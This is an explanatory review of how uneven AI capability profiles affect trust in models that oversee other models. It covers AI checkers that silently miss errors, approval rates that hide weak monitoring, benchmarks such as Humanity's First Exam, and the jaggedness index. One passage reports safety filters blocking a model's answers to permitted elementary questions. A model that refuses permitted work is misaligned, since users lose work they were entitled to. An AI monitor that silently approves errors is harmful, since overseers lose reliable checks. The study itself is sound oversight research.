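# Measuring jagged capability profiles to decide when a model can be trusted with oversight

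## What is a jagged capability profile, and why does it matter for oversight?

A capability profile is a model's measured performance broken down by skill or type of task. Researchers call a profile jagged when the model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, so that it solves some problems that most people can't and fails others that most people find easy. This matters for oversight because companies now use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and an average test score does not show where the checker is weak.

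Suppose a company wants one model to approve the reports that its other models write, and the candidate is excellent at finding faults in proofs but can fail to count objects in a picture correctly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system Liu helped to develop, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another validates them. Running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's own internal model had overlooked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports that leading models from more than one company gave the wrong answer when asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them (the answer is four). These results come from separate tests, but a company could easily have a candidate with both traits. It would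 then have to decide whether that model should approve a report that contains a proof and three charts.

### The terms

An item is a single question or task in a test, usually scored as right or wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and its headline number is normally the share of items a model gets right. The overseer is the model or person that checks the output of another model, called the worker. A missed error is a wrong output that the overseer accepts as correct.

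Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems when the overseer is weaker or slower than they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues focused instead on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Researchers have proposed elaborate protocols for this, such as debates between two models in front of a judge, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use the overseer is often a person who reads one model's answer and decides whether to accept it.

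Increasingly, that overseer is a model too. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using the elaborate protocols in production, but simple approval by a model is already routine. In one mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a separate agent, instead of the user, approves actions that reach outside a protected environment, and Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than one in five code reviews now involve an agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*.

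### Three kinds of unevenness

The word "jagged" covers three different things, and a measure built for one of them can overlook the others.

A model can be uneven across skills, for example strong at algebra but poor at reading pictures. In an extreme case from *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 visual items, while three people averaged 96.1%. People are uneven across skills too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures models against a human baseline. By its definition, a model is smooth if it shares the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, or if it is worse than people by the same margin at everything. The paper's jaggedness index measures only this kind of unevenness, using a single number for the spread of a model's scores around its own average.

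A model's ability can also be uneven within a single skill. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions of the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 scrambled boards. But when given a board one move away from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to shift a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. It failed because its training data contained hardly any easy boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution.

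Bhatia's model is a toy that can only do this puzzle, but it shows how an accurate benchmark score can hide a weakness. A benchmark of random boards would correctly score the model at 99.9%, yet almost never include the boards it fails. To find such a weakness, a tester has to check whether the items a model gets wrong are the hard ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes this check precise by placing test-takers and items on one scale. Person-fit statistics then measure how improbable a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given its ability. A related method, differential item functioning analysis, looks for items that are harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability.

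Finally, a model may answer an item correctly but fail it an hour later, or fail it when someone changes the names in the question. Kelly and colleagues separate these two cases. They write four versions of each item and estimate the chance that a model answers correctly all sixteen times, four per version. The five best models they tested are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but meet the stricter standard on only 85.8% of items on average. This stricter standard measures the reliability floor, which is how consistently a model succeeds on tasks that people find elementary.

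If every answer carried the same independent 3% risk of failure, a model would get all sixteen right with probability 0.97^16, or about 61%. The models' 85.8% is much higher, so their failures must be concentrated on particular items. This makes them easier to map, since a tester can find a concentrated weakness and plan around it, which is hardly possible with random failures.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

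People noticed before language models existed that the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. The usual explanation of this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless because millions of years of selection shaped them, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work.

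Language models changed which tasks machines can do, but their abilities are still uneven. Morris and colleagues note that in 2020 GPT-3 handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a Harvard working paper from September 2023, brought the word "jagged" into the research literature and has since been published in a journal (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). It describes a frontier around the tasks on which AI helps its users. Because this frontier is jagged, two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it.

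Their experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. All first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market through 18 smaller tasks, which pretests had shown to be within GPT-4's reach. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without, and graders rated their answers about 30% higher, or 34% higher for those with the training.

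The others had to solve a business case, made up of a spreadsheet and interview notes, that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The correct answer was found by 84% of the consultants without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 handled the obvious figures but missed a clue hidden in the interviews, and the consultants using it followed its analysis. The answers were rated more coherent as accuracy fell, scoring 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the training.

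The percentages don't measure what AI can do now, because the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023 and later models have long surpassed it. They also don't show how common such misleading tasks were even then, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. The way the failure happened is of more lasting interest, because well-paid professionals, working on familiar material with a bonus at stake, could not tell that the task was beyond the model's ability.

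### Silent misses

The consultants were using GPT-4 as an assistant. An assistant's mistakes may be visible in its work, as when code crashes or a letter reads oddly to the person who asked for it. When an overseer misses an error, it produces only an approval, which looks the same as a correct one.

Testing an AI checker on work whose errors are already known shows how much it misses. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes 16 AI-written proofs of research-level mathematics in which expert referees had found 24 errors. The paper's AI checker found 66% of those errors in a single run, and a simpler checker found 54%. About a quarter of the faults that the better checker reported matched nothing on the referees' list. A false alarm like that takes somebody an hour to dismiss, but the third of the errors that the checker missed would have gone unnoticed if referees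 had not read the proofs first.

Repeating a review does not reliably help. Liu describes a number-theory manuscript that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex on GPT-6 Astra reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one, so the strength of the underlying model did not determine which checker would catch the error. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) likewise reports that models asked about flawed proofs in a well-known 1985 economics paper by Jean Tirole began every time by calling the proof correct. They became useful once a person who already suspected a particular step pointed to it.

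Uneven capabilities make silent misses worse because an overseer's miss rate depends on which errors it encounters. For example, a hypothetical overseer that catches 95% of faulty arguments and 20% of miscounts would catch 87.5% of errors on average in a test with 90 faulty arguments and 10 miscounts. If the same overseer then reviewed a worker whose errors were split evenly between the two types, it would catch only 57.5%, and its approvals would not reveal the drop. OpenAI reports that its reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, but if bad actions are rare, that rate would be about the same whether the agent stopped most of them or very few.

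### What people infer from a hard success

People have to choose which model to trust as an overseer, and they tend to reason about models as they would about a colleague, assuming that one able to follow a research proof can also count mugs. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this habit with 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success had no correlation with human difficulty. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance. They also treated success on a hard problem as stronger evidence of ability than success on an easy one.

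In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI to solve problems from an easy set and a hard set, and saw the result after each choice. The AI was right 66% of the time on both sets, while the humans were right 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard one, so the best policy was to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. Dreyfuss and Raux note that the belief behind this choice, that performance depends on a single ability and a fixed ordering of tasks by difficulty, is consistent with item response theory models. A statistician who fits such a model to an AI system without testing that assumption could make the same mistake as the participants.

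People also expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people estimate the trivia scores of either an AI system or another person in four subjects. Although the researchers had matched the two for accuracy, participants expected the AI's scores to rise and fall together far more than the person's, even after feedback.

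Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how such inferences can lead a more capable model to make more mistakes in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will give it questions from all three subjects, and if the questions are divided equally, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model makes no mistakes because the user trusts it only with arithmetic.

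Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks to see how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised the estimate. Some of the inferences were badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which Llama-2 (70B) then got wrong.

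They scored eight models by how well these expectations matched the facts. For a single question the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone with weight α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. After rescaling so that the best possible score is 1, GPT-4 came first of the eight at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it came last, with 0.379, behind even the small Alpaca model at 0.392. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score is close to the average doubt that people felt about the questions a model failed. People gave GPT-4, in other words, a chance of a little over 60% on questions that it went on to get wrong.

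The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that a language model predicted from the survey. This is too little evidence to conclude that stronger models mislead people more. The safer reading is that GPT-4's clear lead disappeared once mistakes counted heavily, as they do when unchecked work is approved.

One experiment provides evidence against the idea that people read a great deal into failures on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones, and then let them bid to use it. More errors lowered the bids, but it made little difference which diagrams had the errors. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when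 they were on hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The pattern of errors was simple to learn, which may be why it did not put people off. The result is not very reassuring for choosing an overseer, because it suggests that a manager who sees a model fail at an easy task may give that failure little weight.

Impressions of a model are a weak basis for letting it approve work, and a benchmark average can hide gaps in its abilities too. Before letting a model approve work that nobody else will check, people need to know at least how well it catches the errors that the workers it oversees actually make, including errors so elementary that no one would think to test for them.

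## Do current models still fail easy tasks while solving hard ones?

Current models still fail some easy tasks, though much less often than in 2024. The best models of late 2026 rarely get an elementary question wrong, even when researchers have chosen the questions to make models fail. Most of the remaining errors involve pictures. The errors are hard to predict because a model that fails one question will usually answer a close variant correctly.

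### The picture in 2024

In September 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on whether models fail where people expect them to. They tested three model families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and the open-source BLOOM). Each family included small early versions and larger, newer ones, and GPT-4 was among the most advanced models tested. The questions covered arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science, and rearranging information (such as alphabetizing a list), and the team ranked them by how difficult people would expect them to be.

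The models were less accurate on questions that people consider hard, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, the researchers said there was no "safe zone" in which people could trust a model to work perfectly. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard questions, which widened the gap between their performance and what people expected of them. They were also much more likely than older models to give a wrong answer rather than avoid answering, and they did not avoid answering more often as the questions got harder.

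Zhou and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In one, participants judged how hard the questions were and could recognise the difficult ones. In the other, participants marked the models' answers and, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones as correct. They did so even on questions they knew to be difficult, and even though they could say they were not sure. Replacing an AI checker with a person therefore does not by itself get rid of silent misses.

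In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, so the models dated from that year and were already out of date when the study was published. Haya Coll tried some of its prompts by hand on OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, and saw a clear improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Zhou's team nevertheless found the same kinds of unreliability in o1 and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another researcher, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, objected that additions and anagrams are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. A third commentator noted that the people who marked the answers were not experts, so specialists checking work in their own field might accept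 fewer wrong answers.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct evidence on current models is Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google released on 24 November 2026. They contrast the failures they set out to measure with results such as a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central problem in number theory, which had appeared four days earlier.

The exam has 136 families of four prompts. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but require the same reasoning. A model answers every prompt six times, without web search or code execution.

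Kelly and colleagues call the share of correct single attempts pass@1, and the chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right family pass^4. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn at random from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This comes to 1 if the model was right all six times, 1/3 if it was right five times, 1/15 for four times and 0 for anything less. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the score for the family, and the model's overall score is the average over all 136 families. Suppose a model answers three prompts in a family perfectly and slips once in six attempts on the fourth. It is right on 23 of 24 attempts, or 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is only 33%.

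The table below shows scores for five of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning setting the team tried. The last two columns show family pass^4 for two types of task.

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
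| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on single attempts and by 18.7 points when all sixteen must be correct. Part of the larger gap arose because safety filters sometimes blocked Fable's responses and it occasionally reached its output limit before answering. If these cases counted as correct, its family score would be 76.9%. An overseer that refuses to answer is inconvenient, but people can at least see that it has not checked the work.

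Models probably fail everyday questions less often than these scores suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the exam does not target their particular mistakes, but the selection probably still raises their failure rates.

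People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered the first question in each family, typically in about a minute, with pen and paper but no calculator or internet. Individually, they were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores, even after the team removed every question that fewer than three of the four solved. No one had to answer sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. A person with an independent 9.2% risk of error on each attempt would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. The tasks are easy in the sense that most people can do them quickly, but it is an open question whether a person would do them more consistently than the best model.

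### Pictures and reasoning effort

Errors of visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The 73% partly reflects the mix of prompts, 58% of which include a picture. The scores by type of task are better evidence of a weakness in vision. All 18 models do worse on vision than on mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra by 8 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by 21.

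Many of these errors would be easy to overlook. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the failures, and it judged that 40% of the wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. Gemini 4 Carbon, the second judge, put this at 32%. If an overseer counts seven bars in a chart with eight, its answer looks as plausible as the right one. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail in the question and solved the well-known version of the puzzle, or accepted a false premise. An overseer with that habit might approve a familiar-looking argument from which the worker had dropped a condition.

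More reasoning helps much more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across the 18 models, the higher setting added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict rules about wording or format, and 1.9 points on counting objects.

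Lowering effort also affects models differently, even when they otherwise look similar. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall family score drops from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon does just as well. A capability profile therefore describes a model at a particular setting. A company that tests an overseer at its highest setting and then runs it at a lower one has not measured the overseer's capabilities at the setting it uses.

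### Repeated errors and random errors

Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four prompts, its failures were usually confined to one prompt, and it got the other three right all six times. This happened in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model. They also measured a correlation that would be 0 if failing one prompt revealed nothing about the other three, and 1 if every family succeeded or failed as a unit. For these models, it was between 0.09 and 0.20.

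This makes a weakness harder to map than the concentration of errors on particular items suggests. Models are more likely to fail on vision tasks, but it is difficult to predict which picture will cause a failure. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture will probably count them correctly in the next, and a correct count is weak evidence that it can be trusted with another picture.

Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced only 11 failures. The prompt had passed a manual check for ambiguity. If an overseer shares a weakness like this with the model it checks, it is likely to approve the errors it is meant to catch, and using an overseer from a different company may not help.

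Asking the same model again helps only if its errors are random. GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of single attempts and has a 97.9% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, so the extra attempts gain almost nothing. These scores imply that nearly all of its errors come from about a dozen prompts it gets wrong almost every time. Other models are more erratic. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts a model never answered correctly, and the other half from prompts it answered correctly only some of the time.

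Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, have a measure for this difference. They split a model's error into bias, which is the systematic part, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues measured how incoherent the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 were on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. An incoherence of 0 means that a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its errors are purely random. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Errors were especially inconsistent when a model reasoned for longer than usual on the same problem, so an unusually long chain of reasoning may be a warning that the model would answer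 differently if asked again. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but not on hard ones.

The models in those experiments date from the summer of 2025, and the measure requires tasks with a known right answer. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's persistent errors on elementary prompts fit the result for easy tasks. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts made errors less incoherent. Running an overseer several times is therefore more promising for a long, difficult review than for an elementary check by a strong model, whose second answer will mostly repeat its first.

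### Do people and models find the same things hard?

Kelly and colleagues report that people did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%), while models did the reverse, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions. Across 19 narrower categories, the Spearman rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Logical deduction, for example, was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it.

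The way the team chose its questions could explain much of this. Every question had to make at least one model fail. Models are strong at logic and arithmetic, so a question in those areas would probably have to be fairly intricate, which would make it hard for people too. For vision, a simple picture might be enough. People could therefore struggle with the logic questions and do well on the picture questions even if human and model difficulty were unrelated in general.

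The ban on tools probably also lowered people's scores. They had no calculator or character counter and could not copy and paste, and some of their mistakes were clerical. For example, three of four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one.

The two sets of accuracies also come from different questions, which is why Kelly and colleagues compare only the order of the categories. The human figures cover all 315 candidate questions, including many that the team later removed. The model figures cover only the first question in each of the 136 final families, and only two of those questions test logical deduction. The five models used while writing the questions do show the same order of broad categories across all 315, but the team also used those models' failures to decide which questions to include.

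In a like-for-like comparison on the final questions, models did no better on questions that all four people solved (89%) than on those that three of the four solved (93%). But with only four people, one careless mistake can move a question from one group to the other, so this is weak evidence that difficulty for models is unrelated to difficulty for people.

Research on word puzzles avoids most of these problems, because people and models attempt the same items and nobody selects the items for making models fail. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) used 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. In their example, the clues are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession, and the answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Three people attempted each puzzle. The table shows how often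 three of the models solved a puzzle, grouped by how many of the three people solved it.

| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

The models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, although this pattern was less clear for the smallest models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the puzzles that none of the three people had solved. It also got nearly 5% of its attempts wrong on the puzzles that all three had solved, so here too, a task being easy for people did not guarantee that the model would get it right.

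Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a weaker link between human and model difficulty, using far more human data. They used 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, with results from 10,000 players for each puzzle. Models tended to miss the words that people missed, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. One exception was "data", which about 91% of players found but the models missed about 94% of the time. Tuck and Verma tested small models from 2025, so current ones may well find that word, but a modest correlation still allows many such exceptions.

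These results are compatible. Each word puzzle tests a single skill, and within that skill the items people find harder tend to be harder for models too, although a narrow training set can remove this correlation, as it did for Bhatia's model of the 15-puzzle. Kelly and colleagues compare different skills, where the order could plausibly reverse because perception is easier for people than for models. Their evidence for a full reversal is only suggestive because of how they selected their questions, and whether human difficulty is the right measure for a model is a separate question. For someone choosing an overseer, a model's success on hard proofs is some evidence that it can handle easier proofs, but very little evidence that it can read charts.

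### Taste and judgment

Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, describes the remaining gaps differently in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick judged the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and thinks its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe.

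In one example about taste and judgment, Mollick asked the model to make a fun version of a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched the course, built a website, and had other agents check the words and facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. When Mollick asked for commentary on the poems, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes but had noticed none of them itself. This weakness is more worrying in an overseer than poor taste, because much of the job is noticing problems that nobody has pointed out.

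However, Claude Fable 5.2 still makes simple errors. It gave wrong answers in 5.85% of its attempts at Humanity's First Exam. Different conditions explain much of the gap between this result and Mollick's experience. Mollick gave the model text and code projects, with tools and other agents checking the work, whereas Kelly and colleagues gave it one turn, no tools and questions that other models had already answered incorrectly. A person who works with the model as Mollick does may see few elementary mistakes. Mollick's account is also one user's impression of a handful of projects, and Mollick concedes that it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the AI from a vague request.

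### What has changed since 2024

Models are now quickly becoming more reliable on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues had found that newer models improved on hard questions but not on easy ones, which is no longer true. On Humanity's First Exam, family pass^4 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) to 86.9% for the later GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5.1 was among the models whose failures decided which questions to keep, so question selection is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

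Models still have no safe zone, since none of the 18 reached 100% on any of the exam's four broad types of task. They also still tend to answer when they should hold back, as they did in 2024. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they failed. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not look for doubt in the correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether an overseer's hesitation is a useful warning.

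The range of 10% to 40% comes from 2023 models, so it is less clear how often people would now accept a model's wrong answer. People who check current models will see fewer errors. But a count that is off by one is hard to spot, and someone who has seen a hundred correct answers in a row has little reason to recount.

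## How is unevenness across skills put into a number?

The most direct measure is the jaggedness index, J, from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It measures how widely a model's scores vary across skills once each score is compared with people's. J is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on which skills and which people are included. It also can't detect when a model fails easy items within a skill it is good at. An older measure, generality, can detect this because it tracks how success changes with difficulty.

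### Which skills, and compared with whom?

The list of skills can come from psychological theories that divide human cognition into ten to twenty broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, few enough to fit on one chart. But a model's score on a memory test may not predict how well it does at work that needs memory, and a list based on human minds may omit abilities that only machines have.

A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, means more to someone choosing a model for a job, but such lists get very long. The US occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. Any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. Morris and colleagues also suggest using the tasks that people already give to models. A list of those tasks may suit policymakers, but it always lags behind events.

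*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated psychological profiles for several AI systems across eight abilities. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had broadly the same shape. Memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (knowing that an object still exists when out of sight) were among the weakest. If other models share this shape, that is one more reason a second model may miss the first one's errors.

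The reference group can be ordinary adults or experts. If the overseer replaces a specialist reviewer, experts are the more useful comparison, but hardly anyone collects expert scores on tasks as basic as counting.

### Calculating the index

For each skill, Morris and colleagues convert the model's score into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in standard deviations, and clip it at a limit C:

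z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ)).

Here x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores. They suggest C = 3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The clipped scores form the jaggedness profile, and J is their standard deviation:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²],

where N is the number of skills and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores.

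The worked example uses the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Humans average 6.24 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score is therefore (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99, and its visual score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical model with full marks.

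| Model | AIME 2025 | z′ | ARC-AGI-1 | z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Full marks | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

With only two tests, the average lies midway between the scores, so J is half the gap between them. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower J because its score rose more on the puzzles than on mathematics, where it was already high.

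Morris and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two benchmarks. The fall in J is weak evidence that Gemini became smoother, partly because the two human groups are so different. The AIME is for top scorers in earlier contests, according to Asia Maths Alliance's *amc result*, whereas the people who did the puzzles were crowd workers recruited online. If the models' mathematics scores had been compared with those of ordinary adults, both models might well have reached the limit of 3, which would have made J 2.01 and 1.26.

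The standard deviation used for the puzzles, 22.8 points, is also the wrong one. It comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), where it measures how success rates vary between puzzles, but the formula needs the variation between people. *H-ARC* reports that 33.8% of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Whatever everyone else scored, those two groups imply a standard deviation across people of at least 33.4 points. With that figure, J would be 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the drop would be 0.36 instead of 0.60. Most people tried five puzzles at most, so some of the variation is luck, and the right value for skill alone could be lower.

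The results also show why reading a z-score as a rank is risky. Morris and colleagues translate −1.02 into roughly the bottom 16% of people by assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution. But a model that solves 41% of the puzzles beats everyone who solved none, and presumably those who solved one in five, so it would rank above the bottom 16%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes directly counting the percentage of people a model outscores. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the model under the same conditions. This removes the assumption about the distribution, but a percentile stops rising once a model beats everyone in the sample.

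Gemini 3 Pro may also have had more practice at this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a version of Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation, which runs the benchmark, concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. If so, the gain from 41% to 75% may overstate how much visual reasoning improved in general.

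### How the index can mislead

Even with perfect data, J behaves oddly. A model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, because a perfect mathematics score is more standard deviations above the human average than a perfect puzzle score. If the model's mathematics score dropped to about 11.7 out of 15, its J would fall to zero.

J also depends on which skills are listed. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken nine mathematics tests and one visual test, scoring 1.99 on each mathematics test and −1.02 on the visual one. Its J would be 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example, although its visual reasoning would be no better. Anyone can therefore make a model look more even by adding more tests of the skills it is already good at.

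Clipping hides unevenness at the top of the scale. A model that is 4 standard deviations above people at one skill and 40 above them at another scores 3 on both and gets a J of zero. This is harmless when the aim is to find where a model falls short of people. For oversight, however, the model needs to be compared with the worker it oversees. An overseer 4 standard deviations above people at checking code may be unable to oversee a worker 40 above them at writing it.

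Each score in the profile is also an average over many items, so J would not reveal isolated failures, such as those Bhatia's 15-puzzle model had on nearly solved boards. Listing narrower skills in the profile would help only if someone already knew where the failures were.

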